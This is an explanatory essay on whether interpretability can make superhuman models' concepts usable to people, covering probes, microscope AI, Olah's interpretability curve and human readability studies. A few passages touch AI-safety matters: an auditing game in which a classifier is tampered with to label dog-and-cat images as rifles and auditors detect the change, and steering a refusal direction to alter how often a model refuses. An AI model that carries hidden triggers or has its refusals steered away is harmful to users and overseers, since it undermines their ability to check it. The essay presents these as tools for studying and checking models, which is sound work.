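# When People Can Use What Interpretability Finds: Human-Understandable Concepts and Superhuman Models

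## Learning from a model by looking inside it, and the doubt about superhuman models

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained machine-learning model. Most of these models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. A training procedure tunes the parameters on examples until the network produces the right outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A chess program that trained by playing against itself may therefore contain chess knowledge that no programmer supplied and no chess book contains. This knowledge is stored as numbers, and interpretability researchers try to turn it into something a person can understand.

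Interpretability methods have had successes with concepts that people already hold. The doubt is about superhuman models, which outperform the best people at a given task. Such a model may rely on distinctions that no person has drawn. Or people might be able to learn those distinctions but gain little from them, because they can't apply them thousands of times a second as the model does. Looking inside would then be least useful for the models that people could learn the most from and have the most reason to check.

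### Finding a concept in a network's activity

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the network's internal activity, or "activations". For one chess position, the activations at one layer might be a few thousand numbers. Anyone with full access to the model can record all of them, but the numbers are unlabeled.

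Sometimes one of these numbers has a meaning of its own, such as going up when a text mentions dogs. Often, though, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single number goes up sharply for several things that look unrelated to a person. So researchers look at combinations of numbers. If we treat the few thousand numbers as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that stands for a concept, and the further the activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

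Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, and that need not have a natural human description. Put more simply, a concept is a distinction that a person or a model draws and uses. "King safety" in chess is a concept that a strong player and a chess program may both have. The program may also draw distinctions that no player has a word for. An alien concept is one that a model uses and people do not have, whether or not they could learn it.

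The standard tool for finding a concept vector is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. To look for king safety, a researcher would:

1. collect a few thousand positions and have chess players label each one "king exposed" or "king safe";
2. run every position through the chess program and record the activity at one layer;
3. fit a very simple classifier to those records, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "exposed" if the total is above zero;
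4. test the classifier on labelled positions that played no part in the fitting.

If *h* is the activity, the classifier computes *w* · *h* + *b*, and fitting it means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Fitting does not change the chess program. If the classifier does well on the new positions, *w* is the concept vector. Geometrically, the classifier draws a flat boundary between the two groups of points, and *w* is the direction at right angles to that boundary, as *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) describes.

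In a made-up case with only two numbers per position, two positions with an exposed king give the activity (3, 1) and (6, 4), and two with a safe king give (1, 3) and (4, 6). Neither number alone separates the groups, because the ranges overlap. But the first number minus the second is 2 for both exposed kings and −2 for both safe ones, so the concept corresponds to the direction (1, −1) rather than to either number.

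Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute king safety itself from raw information about the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the chess program. If a plain weighted sum is enough, the program probably already represents the distinction explicitly. The 2016 paper found that this kind of separability rises steadily from the early layers to the late ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) reports linear classifiers for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of a language model. For each concept, it marks the layer at which the average score of the positive examples jumps most. The choice of examples determines what a probe detects, so "reasoning" here means the contrast between questions that require chaining several facts and questions that require recalling one.

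*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this dependence on carefully chosen data as one of two main challenges for probing. The other is that a probe detects correlation, so activity may line up with king safety even though the program never uses that information to pick a move. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers add a multiple of the concept vector to the activity while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers take the average activity on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it complies with. Pushing the activity along the resulting direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. But the model may also represent refusal in other places, and there is good evidence that some concepts are not represented as a single straight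 direction.

For superhuman models, the need for labels in step 1 matters most. Somebody has to sort the examples, so this procedure finds only concepts that people can already identify or can label using some other source. It can show that a chess program has a concept of king safety, but not reveal a distinction that no chess player has thought of. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that other concepts remain underexplored.

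### Learning about the world and checking the model

People want to look inside models for two different reasons. One is to check whether the model learned what its makers intended or something dangerous. The other is to use the model to learn about a subject it has learned about, such as chess, grammar or disease. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing learning from superhuman models as a use separate from trust and safety.

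Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, put checking models first and learning from them last among four ways interpretability could help with safety. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), wrote up Olah's views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was accurate. It describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team used to measure progress. One researcher tampers with an image classifier, for instance so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out what the first researcher changed by examining the network's insides, without looking at its mistakes.

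The colleague in that game only needs to recognise a fault, which she can do without getting better at classifying images. Someone who wants to learn from a model has to meet a harder standard, because they need usable knowledge, meaning knowledge that improves a person's own decisions once somebody explains it.

The same limit on understanding therefore affects learners and checkers differently. Suppose researchers can read nine tenths of what a model uses. A learner can still benefit from that much, but a checker may miss something dangerous in the remaining tenth. Now suppose researchers can explain everything, but a person needs an hour to apply the explanation to each decision. A chess player can't use it during a game, but an auditor with a month before the model's release may find it adequate.

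### Microscope AI

The most ambitious plan for the learning use is microscope AI. Olah credits the name to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Most people who think about very capable AI expect it to consist of agents, systems that take actions in the world themselves, and Olah's complaint was that the safety community had simply accepted this despite the dangers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, sets out the alternative in two steps:

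1. Train a predictive model on data about something that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model only predicts and does not run any optimization of its own (any search for the actions that best achieve some goal).
2. Use the same tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

Olah uses Google Translate to explain how microscope AI differs from ordinary AI tools. Google Translate is valuable for the translations it produces. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate. A linguist could use it to look up what determines the choice between two near-synonyms, for example, without requesting a translation. This is a much stranger product than a translator, and a worse one for most people who need a letter translated.

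This approach is attractive for safety because people would not take actions from the model or depend on its answers. In the discussion under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes said the important safety feature is that such a system does not model the consequences of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation. Another commenter pointed out that a microscope AI needs training like any other model, and is a microscope only because of how people use it afterwards. That seems right, so calling a model a microscope does not guarantee anything about what training produces. Hubinger has a related worry about step 1. A good model of the world should be able to answer a question such as "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?", and it is hard to see how it could do so without some kind of search, so predicting and optimizing may not be separable.

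Even if step 1 works, step 2 still has to produce something worth having, and Hubinger regards this as perhaps the biggest uncertainty in the whole proposal. He calls this performance competitiveness, meaning whether a proposed way of using AI, if it succeeds, does the jobs for which people would otherwise choose some other kind of advanced AI. (Training competitiveness is a separate question, about whether a developer can use the method without losing its lead. For a microscope, that includes the work of getting the knowledge out, which depends heavily on the tools.) Microscope AI gives up agents altogether, so the question is whether better human understanding is enough without them.

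Hubinger argues that the usefulness of microscope AI depends on the job. It will not deliver fine motor control, or help with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. He sees more promise in jobs with few, high-level decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research. A company that makes a handful of large decisions a year can easily afford to have a person make them, and if microscope AI has improved that person's understanding, the person might do as well as an agent. Customers and partners may even pay extra for a human decision-maker, because people are easier to negotiate with. Where a person can't do the job, people might use what they learned to build another system that does it safely.

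In a podcast interview the same year, Hubinger again called performance competitiveness the main difficulty, and said he did not know whether microscope AI would be competitive. He added the example of managing a factory, where it would do poorly if decisions had to be made very quickly, because giving information to a few people would not be enough. He also discussed using a first advanced AI to help build a second. People could study the first model to learn how AI systems and their training work, then use that knowledge to build the next. He thought microscope AI would do fairly well there, presumably because designing a system is slow work that people still direct.

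The case for few and important decisions is plausible, but it assumes that people can learn what the model knows. Time to think doesn't help an executive if the model's advantage comes from something she cannot understand, or something that stops working when a person does it. Olah was less hopeful than Hubinger's cases might suggest. He generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and was mostly counting on the other uses of interpretability. But he thought a coalition of developers with a strong lead might be able to keep using microscopes for quite some time, since no competitor would be close enough to take advantage of the slower method.

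### The doubt as an argument

The worry about superhuman models is easier to test once its parts are separate. It rests on four premises:

1. A superhuman model uses concepts that people lack.
2. People cannot turn all of these into human-understandable concepts, that is, concepts that a competent person already holds or can learn with reasonable effort.
3. Even what somebody does manage to explain serves a person less well than it serves the model.
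4. At or below human level, the concepts of models and people largely overlap.

It is plausible that superhuman models use concepts people lack, but superhuman performance does not strictly require them. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to work within existing human categories. Olah thought that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, must have abstractions that human players do not have, though he called this "wild speculation", since nobody had let him examine the program. A program could also win with exactly the concepts of a grandmaster by applying them consistently to millions of positions. Researchers would have to find out for each model how much of its advantage comes from new concepts and how much from speed and consistency.

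The next premise depends heavily on what "cannot" means. It might mean that some concepts are beyond any human mind, or only that learning them would take more effort than anyone will put in. Olah expects something like the second, with abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who internalises them but take more and more effort to understand. The distinction makes little difference to someone who must make a decision within days, but it matters a great deal over ten years, or if AI systems can do part of the explaining. Hubinger suspects that the difficulty would shrink or disappear for an amplified overseer, a person who examines a model with the help of AI.

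The doubt is about superhuman models in particular because of the claim that models and people share most of their concepts up to human level. Without that claim, the argument would count equally against interpretability for every model. Olah's view is that models become easier to understand as they approach human performance and then become alien beyond it. His experience with ordinary image classifiers fits this view a little awkwardly, because he reports that even those had abstractions he did not anticipate, and that he learned more than he needed to about telling dog breeds apart. A professional dog breeder might have been less surprised, in which case the concepts were new to Olah but not alien.

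The premise about usefulness is a separate one, because people might gain little even if every concept in a model had a clear explanation in plain English. It is also the premise most directly relevant to microscope AI. Checking a model depends more on whether anything in it remains unreadable.

### Three meanings of "less useful"

"Serves a person less well" is ambiguous, and people who argue about it can easily mean different things. In an invented example, a chess player solves 50 out of 100 test positions. She studies the insides of a program that solves 60, and afterwards she solves 55. She then starts over from 50 with a much stronger program that solves 90.

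She could now end up at only 52. In that case, people learn less from stronger models in absolute terms. This would be the most damaging outcome for microscope AI, since building better models would make it less useful for teaching people.

Or she could end up at 65. She would then have gained 15 points from the stronger program, compared with 5 from the weaker one, so she has good reason to prefer the stronger teacher. But the stronger program would be 25 points ahead of her, while the weaker one was only 5 ahead. The wider gap matters only if someone is competing. A doctor who learns a better rule for diagnosis helps her patients even if a machine would have done better still, but a trading firm that relies on improved human judgment against a rival's machine goes out of business.

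Finally, she might reach 90 but need an hour for each position, while the program needs a second. She has then learned all the relevant knowledge but is too slow to use it at the pace of the task. This is the difficulty in Hubinger's factory. It goes away for the few, high-level decisions on which he rests his case for microscope AI, whereas more time would not close the earlier gap of 25 points.

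Testing whether people learn less from stronger models requires comparing their scores before and after study across several models of different strength. A single before-and-after study with one superhuman model can show that people learned something, but not whether they would have learned more from a weaker model. Comparing people's scores after study with the model's score shows how large the remaining gap is, and giving people unlimited time shows how much of that gap is due to speed alone.

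### Superhuman at what?

"Human level" has meaning only for a specific task. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) uses AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, as its example of a model that exceeds human expertise. AlphaZero is far better than any grandmaster at chess but cannot translate a sentence. A more general model may outperform the best specialists at one task and do worse than a competent amateur at another, so the same network could contain alien concepts for the first task and ordinary ones for the second.

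Models pass human level at different times in different fields, so the doubt begins to apply at different times too. It already applies in chess, where researchers can test its premises with real programs and grandmasters. Their findings apply directly only to chess. Extending them to a business executive's decisions, for example, takes a further argument, because a chess player can check a new idea by playing it out in an afternoon, while an executive may wait years to learn whether a new theory of her market was any good.

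## Whether models are easiest to understand near human level

The worry about superhuman models assumes that weaker models are less of a problem, because up to human level models and people share most of their concepts. A well-known version of that assumption is a curve that Olah used to draw, with the strength of a model along the bottom and the ease of understanding it up the side. As Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the curve has four stages:

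1. Very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, for instance, is a single weighted sum of the inputs, and anyone can read off the weights.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand. Olah's theory was that they don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that don't quite track the real thing.
3. Models near human level are easier again, because they have room for crisp concepts, and these resemble the ones people use.
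4. Beyond human level the concepts stay crisp but become alien, and understanding gets harder.

At the confused stage, a small image classifier with no room for the concept "dog" might rely on a mixture of brown texture, grass in the background and two dark spots close together. The mixture indicates a dog often enough to be worth learning, but nobody has a word for it.

The curve dips in the middle because the model's concepts are muddled, and it falls at the end because the concepts are clear but people don't have them. If a test shows that people understand a model poorly, its concepts may therefore be muddled rather than alien.

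Hubinger concluded that if something like this curve is right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AI that matches people in general, though perhaps not very far past that point. He thought this would still be pretty useful if AI improves gradually.

### What the curve rests on

Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his interpretation of Olah's views. Olah had confirmed the account, but he sounded more guarded in a later discussion under a post called *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* (the valley is the dip in the curve). He wrote that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously.

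Olah did think there was some kind of trend behind the curve, and he listed what he had seen in image models. The simplest network for recognising handwritten digits, with no layers between input and output, is easy to understand, but a network with one layer in between is very hard to understand. Larger digit classifiers are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies photographs, is noticeably easier to understand, with quite a few individual parts that make sense to a person, and InceptionV1, from 2014, is easier still. Olah described all of these as qualitative observations that nobody had made systematically. They stop at InceptionV1, so they bear on the dip and rise in interpretability, but no observation supports the fall beyond human level.

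Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, did not find the evidence strong even for the claim that models become easier to understand as they approach human level. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about those concepts confidently without knowing how the network constructs them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates some part of a network, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything, which suggests that they haven't understood what that part represents. Filan also argued that familiar concepts can be hard to find. People easily understand human concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A model near human level could likewise have many ordinary concepts that no available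 tool can extract.

Olah offered several explanations for the trend and suspected that quite a few were partly right. Small models might be hard to interpret because they are overfitted, meaning they have memorised quirks of their training examples. The trend might be specific to vision, or even to the models he studied. Or the cause might be superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into its activity than it has numbers to hold them.

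Superposition is possible because most concepts are absent most of the time. Suppose a layer has two numbers and the model must represent three concepts. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). As long as only one concept is present at a time, later layers can identify it from the two numbers. But a researcher who watches only the second number sees it go up for one concept, down for another and stay at zero for the third, and may conclude that it means nothing.

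If small models really have confused concepts, better tools won't help, because there are no clear concepts to extract. If superposition is the problem, the concepts may be ordinary ones that researchers' methods have failed to separate. The dip would then shrink as tools improve, and there would be no particular reason for the peak to be at human level.

### Asking people instead of trusting impressions

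In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units, the separate channels or numbers inside a network. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that excite it strongly and nine that excite it least, then had to say which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing gives 50 percent, and someone who understands what the unit responds to should do much better. The experiment covered nine image models, 84 randomly chosen units from each, and more than 1,900 people. The models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

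People scored about 80 percent on all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. In a second condition, the explanations were synthetic images generated to excite the unit as much as possible. People did worse with these, and they scored lower on more accurate classifiers.

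The comparison starts with GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which is where Olah's observations end, so it doesn't test his claim about AlexNet. It does count against the idea that models keep getting clearer as they grow. If Olah's curve is right, the later models should have begun to get harder to understand, because image classifiers had reached roughly human accuracy on these photographs by then. The evidence for this decline is ambiguous, since scores fell somewhat for synthetic images but hardly at all for photographs.

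Even the 80 percent figure overstates how well people understand the models' units. Zimmermann and colleagues showed this by making the task slightly harder for two of the models. The easy version used the photographs that activate a unit most and least. When they instead drew the stronger photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, which is still very high, performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic explanations it fell close to guessing. The participants had recognised the extreme cases but had learned much less about what the unit does the rest of the time.

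The test also has a flaw. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran it for two of the models, replacing the nine images that most activate the unit with images that activate it moderately. These carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have had to guess. Instead they scored 60 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, apparently because they could use the images that the unit does *not* respond to to rule out the wrong photograph. ResNet-50 had looked slightly more readable in the original ratings, at 83 percent against 80, but it is only about 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 27 above its own. Since this correction reverses the order, a difference of a few points in the 2023 ratings means very little.

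Individual units may also be the wrong thing to rate, because of superposition. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) provides some evidence for this, using an automatic measure whose predictions correlate well with human ratings. As Colin and colleagues summarise it, the differences between models came mostly from a minority of extremely unreadable units, which they connect to superposition. Superposition is Olah's rival explanation, and it has little to do with how close a model is to human level.

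### Newer vision models

Colin and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They used sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature is meant to stand for a single thing. They also replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants saw nine photographs that activate a feature, heat maps of where it responds in each, and one synthetic image. Some then clicked where in a new photograph they expected the feature to respond, while others described the feature in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

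All six models are vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on very large general collections of data and then used for many different tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All four are the same size as the larger of the two models trained on labelled photographs.

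| Model | Learned from | Clicking score (chance 50) | Fit of descriptions (chance 0.19) | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labelled photographs | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
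| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model did worse than ViT-B on all three measures of understanding. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may reach or exceed human performance partly by developing "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. That would be the falling half of Olah's curve. The first two rows weakly suggest the rising half, since the larger of the two models that learned from labels was easier to understand on two measures and equal on the third, but this is only one pair of models.

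The researchers reject the simplest version of this account, that capability makes a model unreadable. They compared each model's interpretability scores with its performance at classifying photographs, dividing a scene into labelled regions, and telling which patches of an image belong to the same object. They found no statistically significant correlations and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

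That conclusion seems too strong. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. All the correlations with classifying and with dividing scenes were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, as one would expect if more capable models were harder to understand. The third task gave correlations near zero. These figures all come from the same six models, so together they give little evidence of such a trend, though they don't rule it out.

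Comparing foundation models with each other gives better evidence that models don't simply become harder to understand as they become more capable. DINOv2 and SigLIP classify photographs about as accurately as CLIP, but people scored roughly 8 points lower on them in the clicking task. DINOv3, one of the most capable models in the set, was one of the two foundation models whose features were easiest to locate. Something other than capability must explain these differences, probably how spread out the features are. When a feature responds to one small part of a picture, people have something definite to look at. Foundation models' features tend to respond over wide areas and blend an object with its surroundings. Across the six models, feature concentration correlated at 0.91 with the clicking score and at 0.99 with how well people's descriptions fitted.

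DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why it did comparatively well. If so, part of the loss of readability comes from how developers choose to train models, and they could choose differently. Colin and colleagues say a direct experiment is still needed to test whether developers could do so without giving up some capability.

The confidence column shows that people felt surest of their descriptions for DINOv2, which came last on clicking and on agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about evidence like Olah's. He had far more experience than a paid volunteer, but he too ranked networks by how readable they seemed.

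### Seeing as people do

Colin and colleagues measured how much each of their six models relied on the same parts of a picture as people do, and found almost no relation between this overlap and how well people understood the model's features. If accurate models came to rely on parts that people ignore, that alone would therefore be weak evidence that their concepts had become alien. A model can also rely on the same parts as people and still encode what they contain in a form that nobody can describe.

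Models whose decisions were more like people's were also no easier to understand in Zimmermann and colleagues' ratings. Earlier evidence had indicated that models trained on more data make more human-like decisions, and the researchers thought such models might be easier to understand. Human-like behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether a person could understand a model's internals.

Researchers can ask people which things are alike and check whether a model places the same things close together. Some of these judgments are fine-grained, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, and others are coarse, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on coarse judgments predicted how well people understood a model, but agreement on fine-grained ones did not. The correlations for coarse judgments were about 0.85 on one of the two collections of judgments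 that Colin and colleagues used, and weaker and non-significant on the other. For people to understand a model, it seems to matter more that the model sorts the world into the same broad categories as they do than that it makes the same fine distinctions.

### Language models

The curve came from vision models, and it fits language models poorly. In OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 read passages of text along with one neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and the team scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the actual activity. They repeated this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much weaker model. A little over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly.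 Other researchers later checked the most confident explanations and found high error rates.

The method worked worse on larger models. If the rising half of the curve were right, it should have worked better, because larger language models are closer to human level. But a low score can have several causes. The team suggested that a network's later layers may be harder to explain. They also allowed only short explanations, and a neuron that mixes several concepts doesn't have one. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. The score therefore depends on the explainer as well as the model being explained, and explainers have improved much since 2023.

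Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the dip exists for language models. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he pointed out that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". The post's author replied that the curve could still be right, because one-layer models might be at the far left, where models are easy to interpret, while today's large models are still in the valley.

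This reply exposes a weakness in the curve, because nobody has said how to measure the horizontal axis. A defender can place any two models so that the result fits, whichever is easier to read. "Human level" doesn't fix their positions either, because it depends on the task, and the post already calls GPT-3, from 2020, superhuman in some respects. Olah himself commented that superposition is the driving force in language models and that their case is quite different from vision.

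A commenter on the post suggested changing the vertical axis instead, from how readable a model is to how much of its total ability people can explain. Suppose a tiny model has 10 abilities and researchers understand 9 of them, while a large model has 1,000 and they understand 200. The share they understand falls from 90 percent to 20 percent, but the number rises more than twentyfold. The large model is clearly more useful to somebody who wants to learn from models, but somebody who has to certify that it is safe faces 800 unexplained abilities instead of 1.

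*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper about distinctions inside language models for which people may have no adequate concept, cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on emotions. Zhao's group used language models' predictions to recover a tree of emotions, with broad kinds dividing into narrower ones, and found that larger models gave more complex trees. People have names for many emotions, so a more complex tree could mean that the larger models come closer to human concepts. It could equally mean that some branches are finer than any distinction people draw. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the trees with people's own groupings.

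### Why models and people might share concepts

An argument that doesn't depend on the measurements also supports the curve. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the world itself favours certain concepts and very different minds will converge on them. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing and keeps what matters for predicting its effects elsewhere. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit by treating its star as a single point with a mass, because almost nothing else about the star makes a difference at that distance. Similarly, an engineer needs only a gear's angle of rotation to predict how it will move the rest of a machine.

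Summarizing a star as a point with a mass helps predict the motion of every planet, comet and spacecraft far enough from it. Any system under pressure to predict well with limited resources, whether a person, an animal or a neural network, therefore benefits from finding this summary. If this is right, a network that has learned about as much as people have, from similar data, should end up with similar concepts, which would explain why models near human level are readable.

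The condition about data matters. People who have never encountered snow won't have a concept of it, though they would quickly form one on arriving somewhere snowy. Networks trained on photographs or text learn from very different data than people do, since people learn from moving scenes they can walk around in. Some concepts also depend more on minds than on the physical world. Anything studying the Earth would probably notice trees, but "betrayal" might come naturally only to a system that has to deal with people.

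A deeper objection is that concepts may not lie on a single scale from worse to better. To reach human performance, a model needs concepts as useful as human ones, but many different sets of concepts might be that useful. One way to test this is to look at a weak model's mistakes. If its concepts were just cruder versions of human ones, its errors should resemble a small child's. If it makes errors that no child does, it is probably developing different concepts, and may reach human-level performance without ever having human ones. Defenders of natural abstraction can point to the early layers of image networks, which reliably contain detectors for edges, curves and colours. They concede that the higher-level concepts in these networks can be strange, and attribute this to the narrowness of the task.

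A single model might also have concepts at several levels. If a third of them were cruder than people's, a third about the same and a third better, its overall performance could be exactly human even though most of its concepts were either cruder or better than people's.

Comparing networks with each other gives a more direct test of convergence. As Pierucci and colleagues recount, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they tend toward one shared statistical picture of reality, even when they train on different kinds of data, such as images and text (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). Two networks never represent an item with the same numbers, so researchers feed both networks the same set of items and check whether items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other.

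Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the measurement with a correction for model size, which can affect similarity measures. The evidence that models converge on one overall arrangement became substantially weaker. Agreement about close neighbours remained, and they named this finding the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. For example, two models might agree that spaniels belong next to terriers and vans next to lorries, without agreeing on how dogs as a group relate to vehicles.

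In the study by Colin and colleagues, models that agreed more with people on broad categories tended to have more readable features, while agreement on fine detail made no difference. They also report that agreement with people on fine detail is already high across models, but agreement on broad categories is lower. So the convergence that survived the correction may be the kind that least helps people understand a model. This connection is only suggestive, because one line of research compares models with each other and the other compares models with people.

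Even if models converged fully on the same concepts, people might not share them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could independently learn the same distinction and people could still have no description for it. The Universal Representation Hypothesis, however, is that the features many separately trained networks share are also the ones most likely to match activity in human brains. If this is right, researchers could use agreement between networks as a rough sign that people can learn a concept.

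### Strange concepts in weak models

If weak models used only cruder versions of human concepts, interpretability researchers could at least practise on them in familiar territory. Arithmetic is a good place to see why this is doubtful. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching some limit, as days of the week do. A person works out that three days after Saturday is Tuesday by counting. A network can do it by geometry. Place the seven days evenly around a circle, so that day number *d* sits at the angle 2π*d*/7, and store the position as the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding days then means adding angles, which the network can do by multiplying and adding the stored numbers:

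cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

If Monday is 0, Saturday is five sevenths of a turn. Adding three days makes eight sevenths, or one full turn and a seventh, which is Tuesday, so wrapping around to a new week needs no separate step. For larger numbers, a network can combine several circles that turn at different speeds. These rotations correspond to waves that mathematicians call Fourier components and use to describe sound and other repeating signals.

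Pierucci and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside language models, and that the models use these circles to do modular arithmetic. Almost nobody adds days by multiplying cosines, but anyone who can read a clock face and remembers some trigonometry can understand the method. A commenter on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* found a tiny network for modular addition "very clean and interpretable", and guessed that tasks with discrete inputs, such as whole numbers, lend themselves to tidy algorithms more than pictures do. So a model well below human level can use a method that is unfamiliar to people but easy to learn, and still be among the easiest models to understand.

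Image classifiers fit this idea less well. Those trained on standard photograph collections rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. People can at least see texture, but classifiers also respond to changes too faint for a person to notice, which can make them confident that an image contains the wrong object. One explanation is that classifiers have learned faint patterns that do correlate with certain objects in photographs. If so, these classifiers use predictive features that people lack, despite being far worse than a child at understanding a scene.

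Zimmermann and colleagues report a small piece of evidence that fits this. One of their nine models was a ResNet-50 trained to resist such faint changes. Synthetic images explained its units substantially better than they explained those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of every other model except GoogLeNet. Perhaps the ordinary network relied on patterns that people can't see, while the resistant one had to rely on visible ones. It may also just be easier to generate clean pictures from the resistant network. For both networks, photographs still explained the units better than synthetic images did.

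The same question arises for language models. OpenAI's team found many interesting neurons in GPT-2 that GPT-4 could not explain, and noted that a neuron might represent several concepts at once or a single concept that people "don't understand or have words for". GPT-2 is not a superhuman writer, so if even a few of its neurons represent single concepts that people don't understand, such concepts appear long before a model is better than people at its task overall.

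This limits what a developer can conclude from a success on a small model. Suppose a team tests its tools on a weak model, finds every concept it was looking for, and plans to rely on the same tools until its models reach human level. Weak models can contain concepts of their own, so even this early the team can't assume that whatever its tools missed is noise. The same is true of each later model, because training may have made its features more local or more diffuse regardless of its capability.

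## Concepts that people do not have

If a concept inside a model matches nothing that people know, it may be one that anyone could learn but nobody has formed yet, one that only experts could learn, or one that no amount of teaching could convey because it has no adequate human counterpart. Only the third kind would permanently prevent people from understanding every concept a superhuman model uses.

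In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Kim (2023) pictures what people represent and what machines represent as two overlapping circles, H and M. The chess concept of king safety belongs in the overlap. The part of M outside H, which Kim writes as M − H, holds the alien concepts. She places move 37 there, which surprised Go players when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. She says players can perhaps explain the move afterwards in pages of detail, but they don't know how to generalise it.

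What H includes depends on whose knowledge counts. Kim, who is from Korea, gives the example of *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and always takes time to grow. She thinks an outsider would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand it. *Jeong* is outside most people's H, but they could learn it. H also changes over time. Only a handful of mathematicians once understood calculus, and now teenagers learn it at school.

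A concept that only experts can learn still helps other people, because experts can act on it or use it to check a model. Teaching then has to start with the people who are ready to learn the concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can't quite do alone but can do with help. Chess champions are therefore better able than beginners to learn a new idea from AlphaZero, and some have done so.

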